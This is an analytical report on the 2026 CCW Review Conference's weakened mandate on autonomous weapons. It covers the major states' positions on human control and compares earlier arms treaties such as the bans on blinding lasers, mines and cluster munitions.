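| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
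| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

On Thursday the draft showed the alternatives in square brackets, which UN texts usually use to mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. It also included a new sentence saying that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This was a serious concession even though the draft still contained the word "protocol", because a protocol that only codifies existing law can be binding and still change very little.

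Nobody seemed to know what Friday's "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty. Reuters saw a draft that day, and its story in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), quotes a plan to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". The Friday draft Løvold describes has nearly the same phrase, so he and Reuters probably saw the same text or close versions of it. Reuters concluded that states would not immediately consider binding rules, but in Løvold's account the draft still proposed negotiating a protocol, which would be binding.

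Løvold counts the change from "framework protocol" to "protocol" as the first of the majority's concessions that night, although it reads more like a clarification. The important loss came two steps later, when the majority gave up the "presumption of a protocol". The presumption would have made a binding text the expected result, and a state that wanted something weaker would have had to argue for it. Without it, supporters of a treaty need everyone's agreement to make the text binding.

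At about 2:00 a.m. the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 a.m. neither was in the draft.

The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected a tactic, since a negotiator who cannot compromise can extract concessions from people who badly want a deal. Brazil was one of the seven countries behind the one-year plan, but it still wanted a deal. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the others on Friday.

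Any of the treaty's supporters could have vetoed the final text, but if the conference had ended without a mandate, they would have lost the only CCW body on the subject. The opponents of binding rules would have lost nothing they valued. This difference probably explains the supporters' concessions better than anything Russia said.

The central change in Løvold's account is well supported. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Thöni confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate". Reuters reported hours of overnight argument over a handful of words. Løvold is the only source for the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions", although the other reports are consistent with it.

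He blames both Russia and the United States in his title, but describes only Russian objections in his account of the last hours. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections too. The United States also opposed binding rules, and on Friday evening Reuters saw American and Russian delegates huddled around Thöni. It is unknown whether the United States would have blocked the word "negotiate" on its own, since Russia was already blocking it.

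### What the parties adopted

The group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and finish in 2028. The mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be a protocol, a political declaration or something in between. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the conference left the expert group to recommend which form it should take.

A single state can therefore still block the text, a recommendation to make it binding, or the protocol itself at a later CCW meeting. Løvold expects delaying tactics at that last stage.

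The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee negotiated a binding treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's group does not know what kind of document it is writing. Losing the word "protocol" was therefore more damaging than losing "negotiate".

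The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one. In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they have asked for the instrument itself. Governments have to be able to adopt an instrument, even a non-binding one, whereas a list of elements can leave contradictions for someone else to resolve, as the September text did on control after launch.

Thöni read the mandate fairly generously, telling AFP that the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" would have made this two-tier approach part of the mandate. His reading allows both tiers but does not oblige any delegation to accept them.

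### Two verdicts

Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. He told reporters it showed that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, also called it a "significant achievement", but she conceded to the Associated Press that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

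The campaigners criticised the outcome. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding instrument. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found the result "disappointing" and warned that the technology was "racing ahead". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, accused the parties of putting off the problem for two more years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute objected that states had again found it sufficient "to just talk about the issue". These groups all campaign for the same treaty, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the outcome was poor.

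The conference also fell short of what the ICRC had asked for. In June the ICRC had called the meeting a key opportunity to launch negotiations on a new protocol. On the third day of the conference, it appealed to governments again in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), warning that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

Thöni and the campaigners judged the outcome differently mainly because they compared it with different things. Thöni had watched the conference lose its formal meetings and nearly end with nothing, and compared with that, any mandate was a success. The campaigners compared the mandate with what about 100 states had asked for on Tuesday and Wednesday. One diplomat from a country that supports new law made both comparisons, telling Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

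### How far "stalled" is the right word

The talks have stalled on whether new rules should be binding. Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a negotiating mandate in 2018. Austria and Brazil asked again in 2026, with five other countries and far more support, but still did not get one. Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI called this dispute an "impasse" before the conference. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he describes policymakers as stuck on whether to write a binding treaty at all and argues that they need a more nuanced approach.

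The talks are deadlocked over legal force but slowly productive on content, so "stalled" is the wrong word for the drafting. The group had no common text in 2022, agreed on a set of elements by September 2026, and received instructions two months later to turn its work into an instrument. The text on human control became weaker along the way, but a group that was merely repeating itself would not have needed to argue over verbs until four in the morning. Opponents of a treaty accept the progress on content partly because the question of legal force remains unresolved. Russia and the United States can join a consensus on wording more easily while nobody has decided that the wording will bind them.

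### Calls to leave the CCW

The treaty's supporters seem to have the 65 parties they need to call a conference under Article 8, but Russia could block a protocol there too, because these conferences customarily decide by consensus.

Many campaigners would rather work outside the CCW. Before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties that banned landmines and cluster munitions. She said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW. Løvold ended his account of the final night by saying that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now act outside the CCW. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the outcome cast doubt on the viability of the whole framework.

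In March, Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's chair, told reporters that Guterres's 2026 deadline would realistically pass without a treaty and that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed (Al-Monitor, 2026). The conference may have made a breakaway treaty less likely for a while. The calls to leave the talks that reporters recorded in November came from campaigners, observers and former military officials, while the governments that wanted a treaty had, in effect, just voted to stay. Governments reluctant to break with Washington or Moscow now have a reason to wait until 2028.

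## What the resisting states said

The governments that resisted a treaty gave different reasons. The United States, Israel and Russia argued that existing law is sufficient but disagreed on what it requires. India wanted more time and worried about civilian technology. China had offered to support a ban, but only on weapons that hardly anyone would want to build. Britain liked most of the September text but avoided saying whether it should become law.

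### The United States: judgement instead of control

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is an internal order and bans no type of weapon. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Guns like the Phalanx, which defend ships under a crew's supervision, are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. A weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for new instructions. This resembles the ICRC's limits on duration and area, except that the commander sets the limits.

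American diplomats prefer "judgment" to "control" because a person can have one without the other. In a 2018 working paper, the United States described an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strike the weapon recommends, and so controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. A commander who studies an area carefully, chooses a homing munition and launches it at the right moment is exercising judgment, even though nobody steers the munition afterwards.

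The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) identifies three arguments that American delegates repeatedly make in Geneva. They say that international humanitarian law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They also argue that a fixed standard of control would handicap American forces against adversaries who ignore it, and that commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon remain accountable regardless. The United States adds that no single threshold suits every weapon, since a gun that shoots down drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city.

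The American position on wording moved somewhat during 2026. In March the delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". In September it accepted "control and human judgement". It also wanted firmer language in one place, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 1 September session. The draft required that the people responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, and the United States objected that they need to actually limit them. It called three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It did not include the ability to stop a weapon after launch, because that is sometimes not feasible.

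The United States could probably accept a detailed, non-binding document on how IHL applies to these weapons, which it has wanted for years. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, it called for much more work on understanding existing IHL. It repeated this request a week after the group finished in September 2026, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory committee, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It suggested a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges in which governments would describe their own practice.

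The word "appropriate" is the weak point because it sets no minimum. Pakistan made this point on 1 September when it distinguished care from capacity. If the duty is only to act with care, a diligent commander has fulfilled it even without any means of limiting what the weapon did next.

The argument about adversaries is also weaker than it sounds. CCW protocols normally apply only between states that have accepted them, so a new one would not restrict the United States in a war against a country that stayed out. But a country could join and cheat, and compliance with a limit on software would be hard to verify.

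### American policy in 2026

The Trump administration expanded military AI in 2026. In June the president directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted extra restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". The Pentagon was applying to a supplier the position the United States takes in Geneva, that the law sets the limits and nobody else may add to them.

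On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, just after the Review Conference, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

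None of this necessarily changed Directive 3000.09. In May, the Lieber Institute's analysis still treated it as the basis of American policy. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions, which suggests that the old ones were still in force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon revised them later in the year. But it could do so without asking Congress or any other country, which seriously weakens the claim that national policy makes a treaty unnecessary.

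### Does autonomy make attacks more lawful?

The United States and Russia also argue that autonomy can protect civilians. A second American working paper from 2018 listed five ways in which it might:

- Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves when they are no longer needed.
- Software can make commanders more aware of where civilians are.
- Software can estimate the effects of an attack more accurately.
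- Weapons can identify, track and hit targets more precisely.
- Machines can hold their fire in situations where soldiers would have to shoot to protect themselves.

The last point is perhaps the most persuasive. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint has seconds to decide whether an approaching car is a threat, while an army can accept losing a robot. Finland, which supports negotiations, made the related point on 1 September that an autonomous weapon could still abort an attack after its operator had lost the ability to call it back.

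However, most of these benefits do not require a weapon to choose its own target. A remotely controlled robot can also wait at the checkpoint, and a munition can still deactivate itself if a person picked its target. Only the fourth item is mainly about autonomous weapons, and much of that gain comes from better sensors and guidance, which an operator could also use.

Critics also doubt that machines can do the legal reasoning. Sri Lanka told the expert group that weighing proportionality and recognising surrender take subjective human reasoning. Better technology may weaken this objection for surrender, but it helps less with proportionality because engineers have no agreed measure of excessive harm to build in.

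Autonomous weapons with a lower error rate could also harm more civilians if armies attack more often. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and 10% hit the wrong target. If autonomous weapons halve the error rate but triple the number of strikes, wrong targets rise from 10 to 15. These figures are invented, but reports from Gaza suggest that speed can have this kind of effect. The Lieber Institute's analysis cites accounts that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, generated tens of thousands of names, and that officers spent about twenty seconds on each before approving a strike. The reported error rate was 10%. Israel's military has disputed such descriptions of the system.

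Lavender recommends targets and is not an autonomous weapon, so it is poor evidence of how accurately such a weapon would strike. It is better evidence against relying on "appropriate" human judgement, because a person formally approved each attack.

Russia told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons already have big advantages for reducing harm, but gave no figures. The claim is plausible for some uses, such as a gun that intercepts rockets over a town. But it doesn't settle whether to have a treaty, since a two-tier treaty could permit those uses.

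### Israel: the result matters, not the procedure

Israel argued on 1 September that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. In its view, the law requires attacks to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and leaves each army to work out how. Israel regarded human judgement and control as ways to comply that the law does not separately require.

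This is a reasonable argument about method. One army might protect civilians by having an operator watch the weapon, and another by limiting the weapon to half an hour in an empty desert. A rule requiring an operator would burden the second army without necessarily making anyone safer.

Israel applied the same reasoning to changes during a mission. The chair's draft required human authorisation for every substantial change, but Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. It argued that software can make lawful adjustments within limits that people have set beforehand. Under Israel's proposal, a loitering munition that found no radars in its assigned valley could move to the next valley by itself.

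Israel could accept a text that applies IHL to these weapons and lists possible safeguards as examples. It suggested saying that control measures "can include, where appropriate" the listed safeguards, which would let each state choose which ones to use.

Israel is least convincing when it treats IHL as concerned only with results. Britain pointed out in the same debate that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires judgements about expected harm and military advantage. Israel has not joined that treaty, but its own proposed wording included proportionality and precautions, which somebody has to apply before the result is known. Its version of the central sentence would have let people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided that the use of [LAWS] will comply with applicable IHL", a condition that doesn't help a commander judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful.

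Israel also has a commercial interest. It makes and exports the Harpy, and a binding rule that humans must be able to intervene after launch could force its manufacturers to redesign such weapons. Israel did not give this as a reason, so it is only an inference that this interest influenced its position.

### Britain: agreement on content, silence on a treaty

Britain has long argued that existing international humanitarian law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. In 2026 it moved closer to the majority on what a text should contain, but there is no good evidence that it changed its position on whether the text should be legally binding.

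The British delegate argued on 31 August that a weapon is not a legal agent and exercises no judgement, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The delegate said that people make the judgements and states put them into effect through measures of control over their forces and equipment. Some of these measures apply during design or training and others in combat, so Britain warned that a rule about one moment, such as the launch, could leave out the others. Japan supported Britain's proposal to link judgement explicitly to these measures.

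The following week, Britain asked for a new mandate that would preserve the momentum and "command broad support". It did not say whether the group should negotiate a treaty. France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, but Britain was not, according to a summary of Guardian reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

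Britain would clearly accept a non-binding text based on the whole life of a weapon, from design to use. It might accept a binding one if its main allies did, but it has not publicly committed either way. Like other proposals for distributed control, its approach may leave nobody able to intervene if, for example, refugees stop beside a radar that the weapon is about to attack.

### Russia: every state chooses its own controls

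At the preparatory committee, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", but it called human control important in ensuring compliance with international humanitarian law. The dispute is over who defines that control, and Russia said states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves.

This position has a practical case. Armies differ in equipment, command structures and communications, and a method of supervision that works over a reliable satellite link may be useless under heavy jamming. A government may also want to keep secret how its forces supervise a weapon, since an enemy could exploit the details.

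Russia could accept more reports like the one in September, or a manual of good practice, as long as the expert group remained what it called a forum for discussions. It wanted the definition to cover weapons whose sensors, command equipment and launchers are separate units, which would widen its scope. But it also wanted to add that the weapon attacks a target "causing death to a person", because the group's mandate concerns *lethal* weapons and doesn't cover damage to infrastructure.

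The second change would have removed a lot from the definition. Bot Mutiny's summary mentions a Ukrainian report from July that an AI-guided Russian drone had hit a propane tank at a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its account warrants some caution. If such a drone had chosen its target and destroyed the tank without killing anyone, Russia's wording could have excluded the strike.

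The larger weakness is that states cannot hold each other to a standard that each defines for itself. One government could count live supervision as human control, while another could count the decision to launch. Austria warned the committee that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The word "preventive" also fits less well as these weapons spread. Panama said that the talks began as a preventive effort but that armies now use such weapons.

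### India: more time, and no stigma

India objected more to moving quickly to a treaty than to the content of the September text. It called the text's elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the Review Conference to endorse them. But it wanted the group to continue deliberating, with enough time to keep up with the technology and to discuss how governments were applying the agreed elements at home. It also reminded the committee that states face different security conditions.

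India's most distinctive argument was about civilian technology. The definition covers weapons together with "technological components", and on 31 August India pointed out that such components are not weapons in themselves and have more peaceful uses than military ones. For example, a camera that helps a munition find its target can also help a tractor avoid an animal. If governments come to treat the components as suspect, exporters may refuse to sell them, a concern India thought many countries in the global South shared. India therefore asked that rules not stigmatise emerging technologies, and proposed a paragraph to protect peaceful uses, based on one of the 2019 guiding principles.

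India's history may help explain why it takes this seriously. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries set up a group to control nuclear exports, including those for civilian use. India did not mention this history in September, so the connection is speculative.

India would probably accept a non-binding instrument that included its paragraph. It might eventually accept a treaty too, since in September it asked for time and did not reject binding rules outright.

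The concern about civilian technology is a better argument for a protective clause than for delay. The chair had already removed the paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons, which was the part of the draft most likely to affect trade. On 3 September, India itself wanted the text to address diversion, meaning that weapons or technology reach people who were not supposed to have them. Measures against diversion normally involve some control over transfers. Panama had little patience for more deliberation and suggested that five days of meetings would be plenty if the group received another mandate without negotiations.

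### China: a ban on almost nothing

China told the expert group in April 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper that month listed five characteristics of such weapons, and as China presented them, a weapon must have all five to qualify.

| China's condition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy after launch | Simple landmine |
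|---|---|---|---|
| It carries enough force to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People neither intervene nor control it during the whole task | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes | Yes |
| It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situation or target | No | No | Yes |
| It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expect | No | No | No |

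The Phalanx does not meet four of the definition's conditions, and the Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s, does not meet at least two. Even a simple landmine comes closer to the definition than either, falling short only because it cannot learn.

The ban would also not cover a more worrying weapon, a small drone that recognises people in uniform, attacks them without approval and cannot be recalled. The drone distinguishes between targets, however badly, so it doesn't kill regardless of target. If its software stays the same after launch, it doesn't learn either. Armies have little reason to build a weapon that meets all five conditions, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. Existing law prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would add very little.

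On 31 August 2026, China argued for a narrow definition, saying that a broad one could cover ordinary weapons that armies have used for decades. It wanted to exclude old technologies and weapons that other rules already cover, and feared that one sentence in the draft would cover missiles. It also wanted the text to cover only weapons *designed* to kill people. The chair resisted this limit, and the final definition depends on what a weapon can do.

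In 2022 China added a category of acceptable autonomous weapons, those that remain under human control and can be suspended at any time. This left a large gap between the acceptable weapons and those China would prohibit. A Harpy that nobody can recall, for example, fits neither category. The other delegations have spent years arguing about the weapons in this gap.

In September 2026, China insisted that human control should be a core element, which put it closer to Pakistan and Norway than to the United States. But it opposed fixed limits on duration and area. It also objected to the phrase "responsible chain of command", arguing that responsibility is a subjective judgement and legal obligations are internal affairs. It wanted developers to build in deactivation and self-destruction only "as needed", a looser requirement than being able to suspend a weapon at any time.

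China could therefore support a binding protocol more easily than Russia or the United States could, provided that the protocol banned only a very narrow class of weapons and let each government decide how to apply human control in practice. China would not have to give up any weapon it is known to have. That may be part of the appeal, although China's stated reason is the need to balance humanitarian concerns with national defence.

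## Weapons treaties that did get agreed

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to five earlier agreements. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995. Other groups of states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, at conferences they organised themselves. The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and a conference it convened banned nuclear weapons in 2017.

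### Blinding lasers, 1995

Sweden and Switzerland first proposed outlawing the use of lasers against people in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings on how the lasers work and what they do to the eye. Doswald-Beck attended the talks that followed as an ICRC lawyer and describes them in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Opponents of a ban argued that blindness is better than death. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a new protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

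Two laser weapons changed the debate that spring. The Chinese company Norinco claimed in a leaflet at an arms fair that its portable laser could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a laser for the M16 rifle that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the Review Conference opened, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would support a ban. The delegates then agreed on the text in four half-day sessions.

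The military powers gave up little. Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies kept laser range-finders, target designators and even lasers that attack optical equipment, as long as any blinding is incidental. But a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars, and Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could call such an injury incidental. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification. The protocol therefore has no inspections and, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, does not prevent states from developing or stockpiling the weapons.

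In June 2026 the ICRC cited the ban on blinding lasers as proof that early rules work. The evidence is fairly good for these lasers, since the Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser during the conference and Norinco apparently withdrew its product. But armies could still shoot the soldiers they were not allowed to blind, so other weapons could fill any gap the ban left. It is a better precedent for a narrow ban like the one China proposed in 2018, on weapons armies hardly want, than for limits on weapons like the Harpy.

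### Anti-personnel mines, 1997

The 1995 conference dealt mainly with landmines and failed to reach an agreement on them. When it resumed in 1996, the parties tightened the existing protocol but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, 75 states that wanted a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back at the end of 1997 to sign one.

According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), the organisers kept opponents from weakening the text by limiting full participation in the final negotiations to states that had signed a declaration committing them to agree a treaty by the end of 1997. Other states could only observe. The organisers also let a two-thirds majority settle disputes over substance, although the delegates never needed to vote. The United States joined the negotiations and asked for a geographic exception.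 It did not get one and stayed out of the treaty, saying that it needed mines on the Korean peninsula. More than 120 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

Anti-personnel mines were easy to define. The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines that explode because a person is present, comes close or touches them, so it leaves out anti-vehicle mines. Armies considered anti-personnel mines useful for defence, but *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes studies that found they had little effect on the outcome of wars. The treaty has no permanent inspection body, but states must report their stocks to the UN, and people can count mines, blow them up in front of witnesses and clear them from fields.

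By 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty's members had destroyed more than 55 million mines. China, Russia and the United States never joined, and Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reported extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, another non-member. By contrast, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reported that the United States made no new mines, used them in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty may have influenced this restraint but cannot fully explain it, because the United States had stopped exporting mines before the treaty existed.

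### Cluster munitions and the failed protocol of 2011

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of these fail to explode on landing and can go off later when a civilian finds them. Israel used them heavily in Lebanon in 2006. A few months later, the CCW's Review Conference declined to negotiate on them, and on its last day Norway announced that it would start a separate process. Only 25 states had supported a declaration on the subject at the conference, but 46 endorsed the goal of a ban in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

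Negotiators defined cluster munitions partly by the number of submunitions they contain. Armies valued them more than blinding lasers, because one shell or rocket can hit troops and vehicles spread over a large area. More than half of the countries with stockpiles took part in the Oslo process, which produced the treaty banning them, but the United States, Russia and China stayed away. By 2022 the treaty's members had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared.

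The Oslo process also changed American policy. The United States had opposed negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW, but asked for such talks in 2007, after Norway began the Oslo process, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*. Four years of work produced a draft protocol that would have banned munitions made before 1980. It would have allowed newer ones with either a failure rate of 1% or less or a single safeguard mechanism, according to The Christian Century's *Humanitarian concerns stall cluster bomb accord*. China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea at least tacitly supported the draft, according to Arms Control Today.

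On 25 November 2011 more than 50 states refused to join a consensus on the draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions (Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs*, 2011). Of the CCW's 119 parties, 76 had already joined the stricter 2008 treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*. The ICRC's president objected that the draft went back on existing standards. Ireland opposed this draft but would have accepted a protocol compatible with the 2008 treaty, according to a statement in the records of the Oireachtas (2012), the Irish parliament.

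Supporters of the draft argued that it would have bound countries with large arsenals that were never going to join the stricter 2008 treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *U.N. Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* added that newer munitions were more accurate and reliable, yet the 2008 treaty banned them too. After the draft failed, the largest owners had no specific limits, and from 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. However, a ban on munitions that were already more than 30 years old would probably have constrained those owners little.

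In 2011 the supporters of a strong treaty could refuse a weak text because they already had the treaty they wanted. The states that wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons had no such treaty in November 2026, and they accepted a mandate most of them found too weak.

### The arms trade and nuclear weapons

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess, before exporting conventional arms, whether the buyer might use them for serious violations of international law, and to refuse the export if the risk is too high. It does not ban any weapon. Britain and six other countries led the effort, and the General Assembly voted in 2006 to start work. But the negotiating conferences of 2012 and 2013 required consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text at the second.

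After three governments used the consensus rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3. The large exporters had already used the consensus rule to obtain changes to the text. The United States voted yes and signed, then told the UN in 2019 that it would not join. Russia, India and China abstained. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India have stayed out.

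This is the closest procedural precedent for the GGE's September text, which a majority could also take to New York and adopt unchanged. The majority would then have a text that Russia and the United States had helped to weaken, with no assurance that either country would join.

The states that wanted to ban nuclear weapons negotiated a treaty without the countries that owned them. In 2015, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to reach consensus at their review conference. A year later, 123 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for a conference to negotiate a ban. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, and the participating states agreed on a treaty after about four weeks of meetings. The Netherlands voted against it, and under a consensus rule that vote would have been enough to block the treaty.

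No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, even though nuclear weapons are easy to define and international inspectors already monitored nuclear material in most countries without them. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reported that nuclear-armed states had recently increased spending on their arsenals. Supporters believe the treaty strengthens the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but that is hard to measure.

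### How autonomous weapons compare

The entries for military value and checking in this table are rough judgements.

| Subject | Definition | Military value | Can outsiders check? | Who led | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Fairly clear, by purpose and injury | Low | Hardly | Sweden, ICRC | CCW, by consensus |
| Anti-personnel mines | Clear, by what sets them off | Moderate | Largely | Canada | Separate conference, with voting |
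| Cluster munitions | Clear, partly by number of submunitions | Fairly high | Largely | Norway | Separate conference, with voting |
| Arms trade | Clear for the arms, vague for the risk | High | Partly | Britain and six others | General Assembly, by vote |
| Nuclear weapons | Clear | Very high | Largely | Austria, Mexico and others | UN conference, by vote |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | High and rising | Hardly | Austria, Brazil and others | CCW, by consensus |

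None of the five subjects of earlier treaties combined a disputed definition, high military value and poor prospects for verifying compliance. Rosert and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons are hard to define because autonomy is a function rather than a kind of weapon. Armies can add it to almost any system and use it for only part of a mission. An autonomous drone may look the same as a remotely operated one. Autonomous weapons also cause no characteristic injury, so campaigners have no equivalent of the photographs of people who lost limbs to mines.

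Under the 1995 protocol, whether a dual-use laser was banned depended on what its designers intended. That test would work badly for a drone with one mode that requires human approval and another that doesn't. Inspectors could count the drones in a warehouse, but a software update could change how the drones behave the day after the inspectors left.

Rosert and Sauer propose requiring human control over all weapons instead of banning some of them. This avoids having to sort weapons into good and bad, but compliance would be no easier to check because it would depend on what people did in each attack.

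The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger uses much the same test as the mine treaty. Negotiators could define this category more easily than "autonomous weapons" in general.

### Making a treaty outside the CCW

Human Rights Watch based its 2022 case for leaving the CCW on the mine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties. It attributed their success to a shared goal, voting, firm deadlines and wide participation. These reasons are plausible, but we can't tell from three successes how many similar efforts would fail. Human Rights Watch answered the charge of bad faith more convincingly, pointing out that states could negotiate elsewhere and keep attending the GGE, and that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others.

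In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW. Only 30 of its parties then supported a ban, and no government had taken the lead as Canada and Norway had on earlier treaties. They suggested trying to change the CCW's practice to majority voting instead. Low support is a weaker objection now, since 98 states backed a binding instrument in November 2026, almost four times as many as had supported the declaration on cluster munitions in 2006. A leading government is still missing. Seven governments proposed a fast route to a protocol within the CCW, but none of them has invited other states to a conference outside it.

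Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have been unusually slow to move to another forum. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* pointed out that the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions moved after one failed Review Conference. Supporters of autonomous weapons rules had stayed through two when it was published, and have since stayed through a third.

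Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes the conference that 65 parties could call under Article 8 as a halfway option, because it would be open to states outside the CCW. The custom of deciding by consensus would still be an obstacle.

A separate treaty could probably include some producers, since France, Germany and Italy have called for a negotiating mandate. It might also influence governments that stayed out, as the Oslo process did when it brought the United States back to the CCW with its own proposal. But it would not directly restrain Russian or American forces, and if it mainly regulated how armies use their weapons, it would remove far fewer weapons than the mine treaty did.

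### The withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the mine treaty in December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that all five exits from the mine treaty are complete. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence explained that military threats to the countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that these countries needed stronger deterrence.

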